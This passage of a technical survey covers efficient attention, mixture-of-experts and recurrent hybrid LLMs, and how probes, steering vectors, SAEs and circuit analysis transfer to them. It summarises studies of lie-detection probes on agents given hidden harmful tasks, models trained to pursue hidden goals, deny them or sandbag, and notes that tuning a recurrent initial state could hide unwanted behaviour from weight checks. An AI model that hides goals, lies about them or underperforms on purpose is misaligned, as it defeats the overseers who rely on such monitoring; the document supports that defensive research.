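The Chinese company MiniMax had more discouraging results. Its MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 models combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, but its M2 model, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

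The hybrid did as well as full attention on MiniMax's initial benchmarks. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on several linked facts. The team then devised a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But they didn't know whether the measure would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computing power, which linear attention was meant to save.

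Sun also listed three engineering problems, all of which he thought were solvable. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and serving software lacked good ways to reuse linear attention's state between conversations or to combine linear attention with speculative decoding.

Many readers took the post as a verdict against efficient attention in general, but the published evidence is narrower. tscholak, a blogger whose team builds hybrids, replied that MiniMax's reasoning strengthened the case for hybrids. MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), compares full attention with a mix of full and local attention, and Raschka gives the results in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. At 32,000 tokens, both versions scored 99 on two retrieval tasks. At 128,000 tokens, on a task that asks for the most common words in a text, full attention scored 90 and the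 mix scored 72. The mix did better on two agent evaluations and one test of following instructions. These results show that local windows can lower scores on long texts, but they don't cover linear attention.

Sun describes a related failure. The team took a model trained with full attention, switched part of it to local windows, and continued training, but performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. They attributed this to heads that retrieve earlier text, including induction heads, which they said form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards. If they are right, the circuits that interpretability researchers study in transformers also make it harder to change a trained model's architecture.

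By July 2026, engineers had solved at least two of the three problems on Sun's list. One was the sharing of saved states, which LMSYS rebuilt as described in the previous section. Another was speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. With a KV cache, the server deletes the entries for rejected tokens, but a recurrent state has already absorbed them. The server could save a copy of the state after every drafted token, but each copy takes 64 KB per head. LMSYS instead saves the inputs to each update, about 1 KB, and recomputes the state from the accepted tokens. K3 produces about 423 tokens a second for a single user with speculative decoding, compared with 113 without it. An early version of the fix recomputed one quantity with a slightly different formula, and the state drifted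 while every output still looked correct.

This suggests that software built around attention delays other designs more than it prevents them. The delay still matters a lot, since getting this far took about nine months.

### Sparse attention

MiniMax itself did not return to linear attention. Its M3 model of June 2026 has three layers of full attention and 57 of sparse attention, and its successor in October has sparse attention in all 60. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that they chose this approach to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible.

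Each layer divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small scoring network compares the current token with all earlier tokens and gives each block the score of its best match. The main attention heads then attend only to the 16 highest-scoring blocks, always including the current block, so they never attend to more than 2,048 tokens. Choosing tokens individually for every head would be more precise, but a GPU's matrix units process scattered tokens inefficiently.

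The order of the computation also affects arithmetic intensity. When the chip reads a prompt, MiniMax's program takes each block in turn and gathers all the queries that selected it, which gives an intensity of about 85. If the program instead took each query in turn and fetched its 16 blocks, the intensity would roughly equal the number of query heads that share a set of keys and values, which was six in M2.

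Lai and colleagues trained a model with 109 billion parameters on three trillion tokens and found that it performed about as well as one with grouped-query attention. At a million tokens it needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token. The actual speedup was smaller, 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text, because selecting blocks and moving data also take time.

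Sparse attention saves computation and memory traffic, but it doesn't necessarily save storage, since any earlier token might be needed later. M3 stores 120 KiB per token, so a conversation of 1,048,576 tokens fills 120 GiB, compared with 27 GiB for K3. Compression can reduce this without recurrence. The larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models has attention in every layer, but by the gallery's figures the growing part of its cache takes less than 10 KiB per token, because the model keeps shortened summaries of earlier text. Developers have good reason to shrink the cache, but recurrence is only one way to do it, which probably explains why developers with similar chips have chosen such different designs.

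Some models now combine recurrent layers with sparse attention. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI trained further from K3 and released in November, keeps the 69 recurrent layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the other 24 layers now attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens. The network that scores tokens for selection needs its own keys, so the cache grows from 27 to 33 KiB per token. GLM-5.3-Flash and an experimental Qwen model also pair recurrent layers with sparse attention. No layer in these three models attends to the whole text, but the sparse layers can still select tokens from any part of it. This access may explain why Moonshot AI could convert a trained model to sparse attention, while MiniMax's earlier switch to local windows failed.

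### Experts need fast links

The feed-forward layer has changed more than attention has, though people have argued about it much less. Mixture-of-experts layers appear in 71 of the gallery's 93 entries, including every model with more than 33 billion parameters. These layers let a developer add weights without adding much arithmetic. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token.

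Keeping the chips busy is difficult. A K3 layer sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so on average an expert processes one token in 56. To use an expert's weights as often as a dense layer's, a server has to process 56 times as many tokens at once. K3's weights also take up about 1.4 TB at four bits each, far more than one accelerator can hold. Developers therefore spread the experts over many accelerators, pool the tokens of many users, and send each token's vector to the accelerators that hold its experts. This works best in a rack with very fast links between its chips. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for K3.

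Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, estimated how long this traffic takes for a Qwen model with 128 experts per layer on 64 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs, connected by links that carry 900 GB a second in each direction. They calculated that, with large batches, moving the vectors takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. However, their formula counts one weight matrix per expert, while they describe each expert as having three. With three matrices, moving the vectors still takes about three times as long as the arithmetic.

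Slower links make this worse, and developers have designed their routers to account for them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, limited each token to experts on at most four servers because the links between servers were slower than those inside them.

The traffic per token is proportional to the number of active experts times the length of the vector sent to each. Elango and colleagues shorten the vector before sending it and use the saved traffic for more experts. K3 does the same. Its predecessor K2 sent 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts, while K3 sends 3,584 numbers to each of 16, so the traffic is equal. At two bytes per number, this is 112 KiB per token in each layer, or about 10 MiB over K3's 92 MoE layers, not counting the results the experts send back.

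Uneven routing adds delay because every accelerator has to wait for the busiest one. During training, Moonshot AI's software copies overloaded experts to less busy accelerators at each step, so that every accelerator processes the same number of tokens. It also sends a token's vector only once if two of that token's experts are on the same accelerator.

### Chips that bet on one design

Most accelerators can run any of these architectures, though not equally fast. A few companies have given up that flexibility for speed. Etched, an American startup, announced a chip called Sohu in June 2024 that runs only transformers. The company acknowledged that the chip would be useless if state-space models or some other architecture replaced transformers. Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds the weights of one model into the chip. Its first product, from February 2026, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

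Even a partial shift away from the transformer could hurt a transformer-only chip. Almost three quarters of K3's token-mixing layers are recurrent, so a chip that can't run recurrent layers can't run K3. Sparse attention and MoE layers differ less from the standard transformer, but they require the chip to fetch different tokens or experts each time, which may not suit a design made for regular computations. By Hooker's figures on how long a chip takes to develop and pay off, a transformer-only chip is a long-term bet, while the share of new gallery entries that use full attention in every layer fell from about 31 to 10 percent within a year.

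New weights are a bigger risk to Taalas than new architectures, because even an improved version of the same model needs a new chip. Moonshot AI alone published five sets of weights between January and November 2026. A fixed-weight chip makes the most sense for a task where an older model remains good enough for years.

### The wager on attention

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will. In April 2026, his chances were 64 percent on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the bet. One trader had stopped betting against him because they expected researchers to turn from new architectures to better reinforcement learning. On a similar question that the forecasting site Metaculus opened in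 2024, 19 forecasters gave transformers a 98 percent chance in November 2025.

As of early December 2026, the bet is still open. Frankle looks likely to win if its terms are read loosely, since every model in the gallery contains attention. The outcome is harder to judge on a strict reading. K3 might not count as transformer-like, but it trailed closed models on most benchmarks, and nobody outside the companies that make those models knows how many attention layers they have.

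### What is left of the plain transformer

The models in the gallery still turn text into tokens, pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and then compute a score for every possible next token. They all use attention, but only 19 use full attention in every layer, and fewer than a quarter still have a single feed-forward network in each layer.

The residual stream has changed less often, but it matters more for safety methods because most of them read or edit it. At least 13 entries, 11 of them since July, have several parallel streams or let layers use the outputs of much earlier layers directly. Raschka reports that Kimi K3's version, called attention residuals, slightly improves predictions but adds about 4 percent to the cost of training and 2 percent to the cost of running the model, so efficiency doesn't explain the change. Chips account for much of the move to recurrence,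 sparse attention and experts, but safety researchers also have to deal with changes that developers made even though they made models more expensive to train and run.

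## Do probes and steering vectors work on recurrent models?

Most hybrids still pass a vector for each token through a residual stream, so methods that read or edit that vector should work on them. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether such methods transfer from transformers to Mamba and RWKV, which use recurrence alone. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (AAAI 2025) uses "RNN", or recurrent neural network, for any model that generates text with a fixed amount of memory. It covers steering vectors, lenses and probes, but not circuit analysis. The largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, which is small now, and the researchers deliberately left out hybrids.

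### Steering Mamba and RWKV

The steering test used pairs of prompts, each containing a two-choice question and an answer. The answer showed a certain behaviour in one prompt but not in the other. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preferring immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour and layer, the steering vector was the usual difference between the average residual vectors for the two kinds of prompt, taken at the answer letter. This vector was then multiplied by a number between about −3 and 3 and added to the residual stream.

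One steering test compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. In a larger pair, RWKV-v5 7B responded less than Llama-2-7B on some behaviours, including those two, but more predictably, since a larger steering multiplier did not always have a larger effect on Llama. All these figures come from the layer where steering worked best, so they overstate how well it typically works in both kinds of model. Steering was also weak on BTLM, so the test can't show precisely how much recurrence reduces its effect.

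Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state. They computed the same difference from sₗ, the state at layer l:

v_state = mean(sₗ with the behaviour) − mean(sₗ without it)

This changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Using both vectors together usually helped slightly, but the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Their explanation is that steering the residual stream may already change the state. The Mamba-2 update shows how this would happen. Suppose steering shifts a head's input xₜ by the same vector u at every token, and ignore any effect on αₜ, Δₜ and Bₜ. The difference Dₜ between the steered and unsteered states then follows

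Dₜ = αₜ Dₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ uᵀ

The state therefore accumulates copies of u, which fade at the usual rate. A state vector computed from the same prompts probably shifts the state in a similar direction, so adding it partly repeats a change already made.

State steering does have a practical advantage, because software can edit the state once and the model carries the change forward, whereas software has to add a residual steering vector at every generated token. Paulo and colleagues subtracted RWKV's state for "Write in English" from its state for "Use French" and added half the difference to the state just before the model's answer. Asked in English for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. They give a few such examples but no success rate.

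### Lenses and tied embeddings

The tuned lens worked on recurrent models much as it does on transformers. In three sizes of Mamba and in RWKV-v4 3B, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell steadily with depth.

Mamba's lenses did worse than the others in early layers, probably because Mamba ties its embeddings, using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into logits. In early layers, the residual vector is still close to the current token's embedding. Multiplying it by the matrix compares it with every token's embedding, and the best match is the current token. After "I like this", an early lens therefore returns "this" instead of a guess at the next word. A transformer with tied embeddings should show the same effect, so it isn't due to recurrence.

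### Probes on models that answer falsely

For the probe test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mamba and BTLM on eleven question-answering tasks. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and falsely if it mentioned "Bob". The researchers then trained linear probes to recognise correct answers from the residual stream, using only easy questions that mentioned "Alice". They tested the probes on hard questions that mentioned "Bob", which the model was supposed to answer falsely.

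The scores below are AUROCs, averaged over the tasks. An AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each of its two possible answers.

| Kind of probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
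| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The BTLM probe on contrast pairs averages 0.71 across the eleven tasks. The 0.52 in the paper's summary is the probe's score on the last task alone.

Mamba scored slightly higher on average than BTLM with every kind of probe, but results varied widely between tasks. Probes on Mamba reached 0.98 on the sentiment of a text and were at chance on modular addition and squaring. BTLM's probes failed on the same two tasks. When the prompt mentioned Alice, Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on modular addition, so a probe had little information to find. Mamba scored 0.77 on squaring, so the probes seem to have missed information that the model had.

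They also built an anomaly detector that flags a prompt if the probes' outputs across all layers are unusual compared with those for easy Alice questions. It distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM. This small gap was the recurrent model's clearest disadvantage.

### Scaling activations in Mamba

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" in a different sense, to mean multiplying selected activations in one layer by a fixed number. The paper reports that this raised scores by an average of 8.27 percent across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. According to the paper, information in Mamba passes through a few dominant activation subspaces, and amplifying them relieves a bottleneck.

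In layer 20 of Mamba-130M, the procedure selected 668 of 768 subspaces, or 87 percent, which is too many to call a narrow bottleneck. The intervention multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2, so it changed more than three quarters of all the subspaces in the layer.

They also report that disturbing these subspaces raised Mamba's perplexity on factual prompts by 394.1 percent. That figure matches one of the nine kinds of fact in their table, the original network of a television programme. Across all nine, perplexity rose by 46 to 475 percent, with a median of 128. In the transformer GPT-2 Small, it fell for seven of the nine. This suggests that the parts they disturbed in GPT-2 did not hold the facts, so the two models are hard to compare.

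The benchmark gains are uncertain too. For Mamba, Sunku Mohan and colleagues give an average improvement of 23.32 percent and a largest improvement of 17.5 percent, but an average can't exceed the largest value if both figures measure the same thing. They report the largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in their comparison of layers, the best steered model scores 72.5 percent on it, the same as the unsteered one. Two of the seven models are altered versions of Mamba that they made. Their long-context tests use texts of only 100 to 1,000 tokens, and Mamba-130M gets 100 percent accuracy on one of these tests, LongBench v2, which its designers meant to be very difficult.

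The selection procedure seems to matter, since scaling randomly chosen subspaces in the same layer lowered the IFEval score to 67 percent, and scaling those with the highest variance lowered it to 33.5 percent. But the intervention is meant to improve capability and uses no direction for honesty, refusal or any other behaviour, so it provides no evidence about whether steering for alignment transfers.

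### Probes on large hybrids

By late 2026 there was much better evidence for probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on five Qwen3.5 models with up to 397 billion parameters, three Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3. Most of the token-mixing layers in these models are recurrent. For example, Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026).

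The training set contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a statement that the speaker should know is false. The main test ran each model as an agent in simulated office and coding environments, sometimes with instructions to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside the official one. After each step, the software appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It supplied the answer "No", then "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two.

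The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that flagged one percent of innocent steps, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. Probes also cost far less to run. However, the agents were following instructions to misbehave, and a model that misbehaved unprompted might have different internal activations.

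On Kimi K3, the simplest probes, linear ones that each read one token at one layer, scored 0.89, while probes that combined many tokens and layers scored 0.98. On the other large models, all the probe designs scored within 0.05 of each other. Those models are mostly recurrent too, so recurrence is an unlikely cause of K3's larger gap. K3's linear probes also did about as well as Qwen's on held-out examples from the training set (0.923 and 0.925), so they could read the information but generalised less well to agents. One possible reason is K3's attention residuals, which let layers use the outputs of much earlier layers.

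Probes also transferred to Qwen3.6-27B in an experiment where eight copies of the model had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five copies, but only 0.63 for one that was supposed to underperform at mathematics. A much simpler method, comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie, did about as well (a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908).

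### SAEs, lenses and steering on large hybrids

Training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream seems to work on hybrid models without changes to the method. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released autoencoders for every layer of three plain Qwen3 transformers and four Qwen3.5 hybrids, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The same training recipe worked for both families and left almost no features permanently inactive. Activations with extreme values, which make training unstable, were most common in two of the plain transformers. But the published steering examples and the toxicity classifier use the Qwen3 transformers, so they don't show how useful the hybrids' features are.

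The logit lens does badly on large hybrids. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five hybrids with 30 billion to more than 300 billion parameters, applying the output step to the residual stream at 63 to 89 percent of each model's depth. The KL divergence between the result and the model's real predictions, which is zero when the two are identical, was 6.8 to 11.1 nats per token. A uniform guess over 150,000 tokens would give at most 11.9, so the lens was close to useless.

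The same vectors still contained most of the information needed for prediction. When Ma and colleagues used them to fill the caches and recurrent states of all the deeper layers, the predictions changed by less than 0.1 nats. The information was apparently in a form the output step couldn't decode, which is the problem the tuned lens corrects. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a similar failure on hybrids. Ranking concepts by their softmax probability at a middle layer gave only noise, while measuring the cosine between vectors worked. Logit lenses can fail on plain transformers too, so recurrence may not be the cause of either failure.

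Few published studies have tested steering on large hybrid models, and hardly any have targeted safety-related behaviour. The best evidence that steering should work on these models comes from research on how it affects transformers.

### Why a vector for each token survives

Like an attention layer, a recurrent layer takes in each token's residual vector and adds its output to the residual stream. A recurrent head can affect the next token only through that output, so a probe can still read its contribution and a steering vector can still change it.

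This alone doesn't guarantee that steering will work, since a steering vector's effect might depend on what the layers do with it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that vectors that control refusal in transformers mostly change the content that attention heads copy, and have little influence on which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing all the attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.83 percent across three model families. A recurrent head also writes and returns values, though without softmax attention, so steering has a similar path through it.

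In recurrent layers, though, a constant steering vector may have the side effect of building up in the state. Ma and colleagues found that the values a head writes share a large common component. Because the update is linear, this component builds up in the state as a single table, aṽᵀ, which they call the state sink. Here ṽ is the head's average value and a is a vector that changes with the text. By the formula for Dₜ, a steering vector should build up in the same way.

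The heads in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention normalise their output, so a larger constant part leaves less room for the rest. If b is the part of the output that comes from the sink and r the part that comes from the remaining content, the share of r after normalisation is proportional to

|r| / √(|b|² + |r|²)

In a typical head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, b is about 2.3 times as long as r, which makes this ratio 0.40. If steering doubled b, the ratio would fall to 0.21. Strong steering could therefore make a head pass on much less information about the text, though this is a prediction from the formula, not a measurement.

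### What stays hidden in the recurrent state

A probe on the residual stream has access only to what the layers read from the recurrent state at the current token. Suppose a head adds 1 to one entry of its state whenever the text contains a sign that the model is being tested. The residual stream may represent each sign as it appears, but the running total enters the stream only when a later query reads that entry. Until then, the probe can miss the total.

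A transformer's KV cache can also hold information that the current token doesn't use. But each cache entry belongs to one token and never changes, so a researcher can look at that token's residual vector instead. This doesn't work for a recurrent model's running total, which combines many tokens. Follow-up questions like the ones Hollinsworth and colleagues used may help, because answering them should make the model read relevant parts of its memory into the residual stream.

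Experiments on pure Mamba models confirm that the recurrent state holds extra information. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes lenses for both the residual stream and the state in four Mamba models. In Mamba-2, the score for recovering the intermediate steps of multi-step reasoning questions was 0.475 from the residual stream, 0.557 from the state and 0.679 from both together. Reading the state helped in all four models.

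The advantage seems smaller in hybrids. In *S0 Tuning* (2026), a probe on the state of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid reached an AUROC of 0.93 for task-relevant information in programming problems, compared with 0.90 for a probe on the residual stream. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

Hybrids may keep less in the recurrent state because they also have a KV cache. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes a direct test in which hybrids read a text and then answered a question with either the KV cache or the recurrent state reset. It concludes that the state doesn't work as a memory for looking up particular items.

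Measurements by Ma and colleagues suggest that much of the state is also short-lived. In the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, content fades over about 17 tokens. But in 28 percent of heads it lasts for more than 100 tokens, so those heads could still hold a total that builds up slowly.

### Reading and editing the state directly

The recurrent state is much larger than the vectors that probes usually read. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 36 recurrent layers with 48 heads each, and each head stores a 128 × 128 matrix. The full state therefore holds 28.3 million numbers, about 58 times as many as the residual stream holds for one token across all 48 layers.

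Most of the state's energy (the sum of its squared entries) carries little information about the text. The sink accounts for 75 percent of this energy in the median head, and its direction is nearly the same even when the input is random tokens. When Ma and colleagues replaced each head's sink with its average over other prompts, the loss rose by only 0.002 nats per token. The rest of the state is fairly simple, with 90 percent of its energy in a median of six directions. Researchers should therefore probably remove the sink before probing the state.

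Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, adapted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the recurrent state. An ordinary SAE feature is a vector, but each token writes a matrix of the form kvᵀ to a Gated DeltaNet's state. Young gave the features the same form, so that a feature can replace a single write. In 92.4 percent of cases in Qwen3.5-0.8B, replacing a write with the best-matching feature disturbed the predictions less than deleting it did. The same was true in 88.1 percent of cases in a small Mamba-2 model, with features adapted to its update.

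Beating deletion is a weak test, yet the features passed it only 48 percent of the time in the larger Qwen3.5-4B, even though that model's SAE reconstructed the state more accurately than the 0.8B model's SAE did. Young concludes that training for accurate reconstruction doesn't ensure that features match what the model writes.

Editing the state also gave mixed results. Young chose words that Qwen3.5-0.8B ranked between 100th and 1,000th as the next token, and wrote a direction for each into the state at three positions. The share of these words that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33 to 100 percent. Across all the kinds of words tested, the share rose only from 8 to 25 percent, and the same method had no effect on Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had already steered a model through the state of a recurrent layer in 2024, although Young presents this work as apparently the first to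 do so.

A single edit may not last long in a hybrid model. Ma and colleagues removed everything except the sink once, at the end of the prompt, and the loss over the next 512 tokens rose by 0.067 nats per token. It rose by 1.66 nats per token when they repeated the removal after every token. The model evidently rebuilds most of the content as it processes new tokens, and it would probably overwrite much of a steering edit too.

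An edit at the start of a text can have a much larger effect. *S0 Tuning* adjusts the initial state of the recurrent layers. Tuning 12.6 million numbers raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on the programming problems from 48.8 to 72.2 percent, and the 9B model's score rose from 32.1 to 76.1 percent. The 9B model had started below the 4B model, so part of its gain may come from correcting the format of its answers. The edit probably still has an effect after the initial state fades because the attention layers cache keys and values while that state's influence is strong. The same technique could presumably install an unwanted behaviour, and a developer who checked only the model's weights would not find it.

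## Can transformer circuits be found in state-space and hybrid models?

Probes and steering vectors need only a vector for each token, but circuit analysis explains a behaviour through particular components, which differ between recurrent and attention layers. The original Mamba has no attention heads to ablate and no feed-forward layers. Each of its layers moves information between tokens first with a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, and then with a recurrent state, which carries information further. The layer then multiplies the result by a gate computed from the current token and adds it to the residual stream.

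### Attention weights inside a recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, found a substitute for attention weights by writing out the recurrence in full, as Dao and Gu later did for Mamba-2. In the original Mamba, each channel (one coordinate of the layer's internal vectors) has its own small state. For a single channel, the layer computes

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

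yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's input at token t, hₜ is its state and yₜ is its output. The layer calculates Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the text. The state starts at zero, so for three tokens it develops as follows:

h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Multiplying the last line by C₃ gives the output at the third token:

y₃ = (C₃A₃A₂B₁) x₁ + (C₃A₃B₂) x₂ + (C₃B₃) x₃

Each bracket is the weight of one earlier input in the current output, which is also what an attention weight is. Arranged by output and input, the brackets form an implicit attention matrix. Suppose that the state is a single number, that B is 1, 0.2 and 0.5 at the three tokens, that C is 1, 1 and 2, and that A₂ = 0.9 and A₃ = 0.5. The matrix is then

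| | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at token 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Output at token 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the inputs are 3, 1 and 2, the last row gives 2.7 + 0.2 + 2 = 4.9, the same as running the recurrence. The matrix also allows a more precise intervention than keeping token 1 out of the state, which would change every later output. Setting the 0.9 in the last row to zero cuts the output at token 3 to 2.2 and leaves the output at token 2 unchanged.

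Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these weights can be negative, and no softmax makes each row sum to one, so a weight of 0.9 can't be read as a share of the row's total. There are also far more matrices of weights. *LaTIM* (2025) gives the example of a 370-million-parameter Mamba model with 48 layers of 1,024 channels each, which has about 49,000 matrices for every text, too many to inspect by hand. Mamba-2 needs fewer because all the channels in a head share one matrix. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) uses the same derivation for Mamba-2 in models that process video.

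Averaging the matrices makes them manageable but loses information, since positive and negative weights can cancel. Sunku Mohan and colleagues averaged them over heads to help choose which activations to scale. They describe the resulting score as measuring how strongly each token contributes to the state. But their formula, as written, adds up the weights that a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens, so it measures how much the token receives.

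The matrix also leaves out the layer's convolution, which comes before it, and the gate, which comes after it. Because of the convolution, x₂ already contains some information about token 1. The matrix doesn't show which tokens set the weights either. In the example, A₃ depends on token 3 and halves what remains of token 1, but the matrix shows only the product. A token can therefore erase earlier information without having any noticeable weight itself.

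Ali and colleagues tested the matrices mainly on image classifiers. They blacked out parts of each image in order of relevance, according to the weights, and measured the remaining accuracy. When they removed the most relevant parts first, Mamba scored 17.3 and a comparable transformer 20.7. A lower score is better in this test, because accuracy should fall quickly if the weights identify the important parts. When they removed the least relevant parts first, where a higher score is better, Mamba scored 34.0 and the transformer 40.8. Mamba's accuracy was lower in both tests, but Ali and colleagues point out that this may only mean it copes less well with missing patches. The weights do seem to carry useful information, but this test can't rank the two architectures.

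### Blocking information between tokens

In attention knockout, researchers set the attention weight between two tokens in a transformer to zero and check whether the model still gives the right answer. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried the equivalent in Mamba-2.8B by subtracting one token's contribution from another token's output. The model could often still use information from the blocked token, both when copying text and when recalling facts.

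They attribute this to the convolution, which spans four tokens, so the three tokens after the blocked one also carry some of its information into the state. A researcher can't subtract that information exactly because the layer applies a nonlinear function after the convolution.

Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blunter intervention. In ten neighbouring layers at a time, they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which hides the token from all later ones. On 700 facts, hiding the tokens outside the subject's name in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50 percent. Hiding the subject also lowered this probability, both in the first layers, where the model probably assembles a name from several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, where it seems to pass the subject's information on to later tokens.

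A year later, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set single entries of the implicit matrix to zero despite the leak. They used 672 facts that all their main models completed correctly, and blocked information from flowing to the final token in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Cutting the final token off from the fact's subject in the later middle layers made the right answer less likely in Mamba, Mamba-2, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and the transformer GPT-2.

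The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A blocked token can leak enough information for the model to keep using it, while the block still makes the right answer less probable. The leak would mostly make effects look smaller than they are, so it casts little doubt on the drop that Endy and colleagues found but makes their null results harder to trust.

The models also differed by architecture. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token of the prompt. GPT-2 used the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", mainly in its earliest layers, whereas the Mamba models used them in later ones. Three sizes of Llama 3 and two Mistral models generally behaved like GPT-2, which suggests the differences come from the architecture.

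In the original Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, stopping the final token from reading its own input in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right answer, which has not yet been explained. In the original Mamba, the probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. These layers may normally lower this probability, but the knockout may also push the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Endy and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their method in general.

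They also tried an experiment that has no transformer equivalent. Each channel of a Mamba layer has a learned rate of forgetting, so they could block the subject's information in only the third of the channels that forget most slowly, or only the third that forget fastest. Blocking it in the slow channels had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all of them, and blocking it in the fast ones had almost none. This is close to what one would expect, since a channel that forgets within a few tokens can't carry a name to the end of a sentence. But it means a researcher can tell from the weights which channels to examine first.

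### Tracing and editing facts

Patching needed much less adaptation than knockout. Sharma and colleagues ran Mamba-2.8B on prompts such as one about the sport that Michael Jordan played, then on the same prompt with Pelé's name in it. They restored one internal vector at a time from the first run and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

indirect effect = (p_patched − p_changed) / (p_original − p_changed)

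Each p is the probability of the original answer, here basketball, in one of the three runs. An effect of 1 means that a single vector fully restores this probability.

Across 400 facts, the residual stream mattered in two places, as it does in transformers. Up to about layer 46, restoring it helped at the last token of the subject's name. After that, restoring it at the final token of the prompt recovered almost all of what had been lost. The comparison transformer, Pythia-2.8B, showed a similar but less sharp division between earlier and later layers.

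The components matched less closely. In a transformer, the feed-forward layers matter at the subject and attention matters at the end of the prompt. Mamba's recurrent part behaved like attention and mattered only at the end, but nothing in Mamba behaved like the feed-forward layers. The gate's effects were strongest at the subject but very weak even there. The layer's output matrix, which combines the gated and recurrent parts, mattered at both positions, so no single component stood out as the one that stores facts.

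This raised a practical problem for editing. Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes a fact in a transformer by altering one feed-forward matrix W. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The researcher takes the vector that enters the matrix at the subject's last token as the key k, and searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. The edit then adds a product of two vectors, Δ, so that

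(W + Δ) k ≈ v

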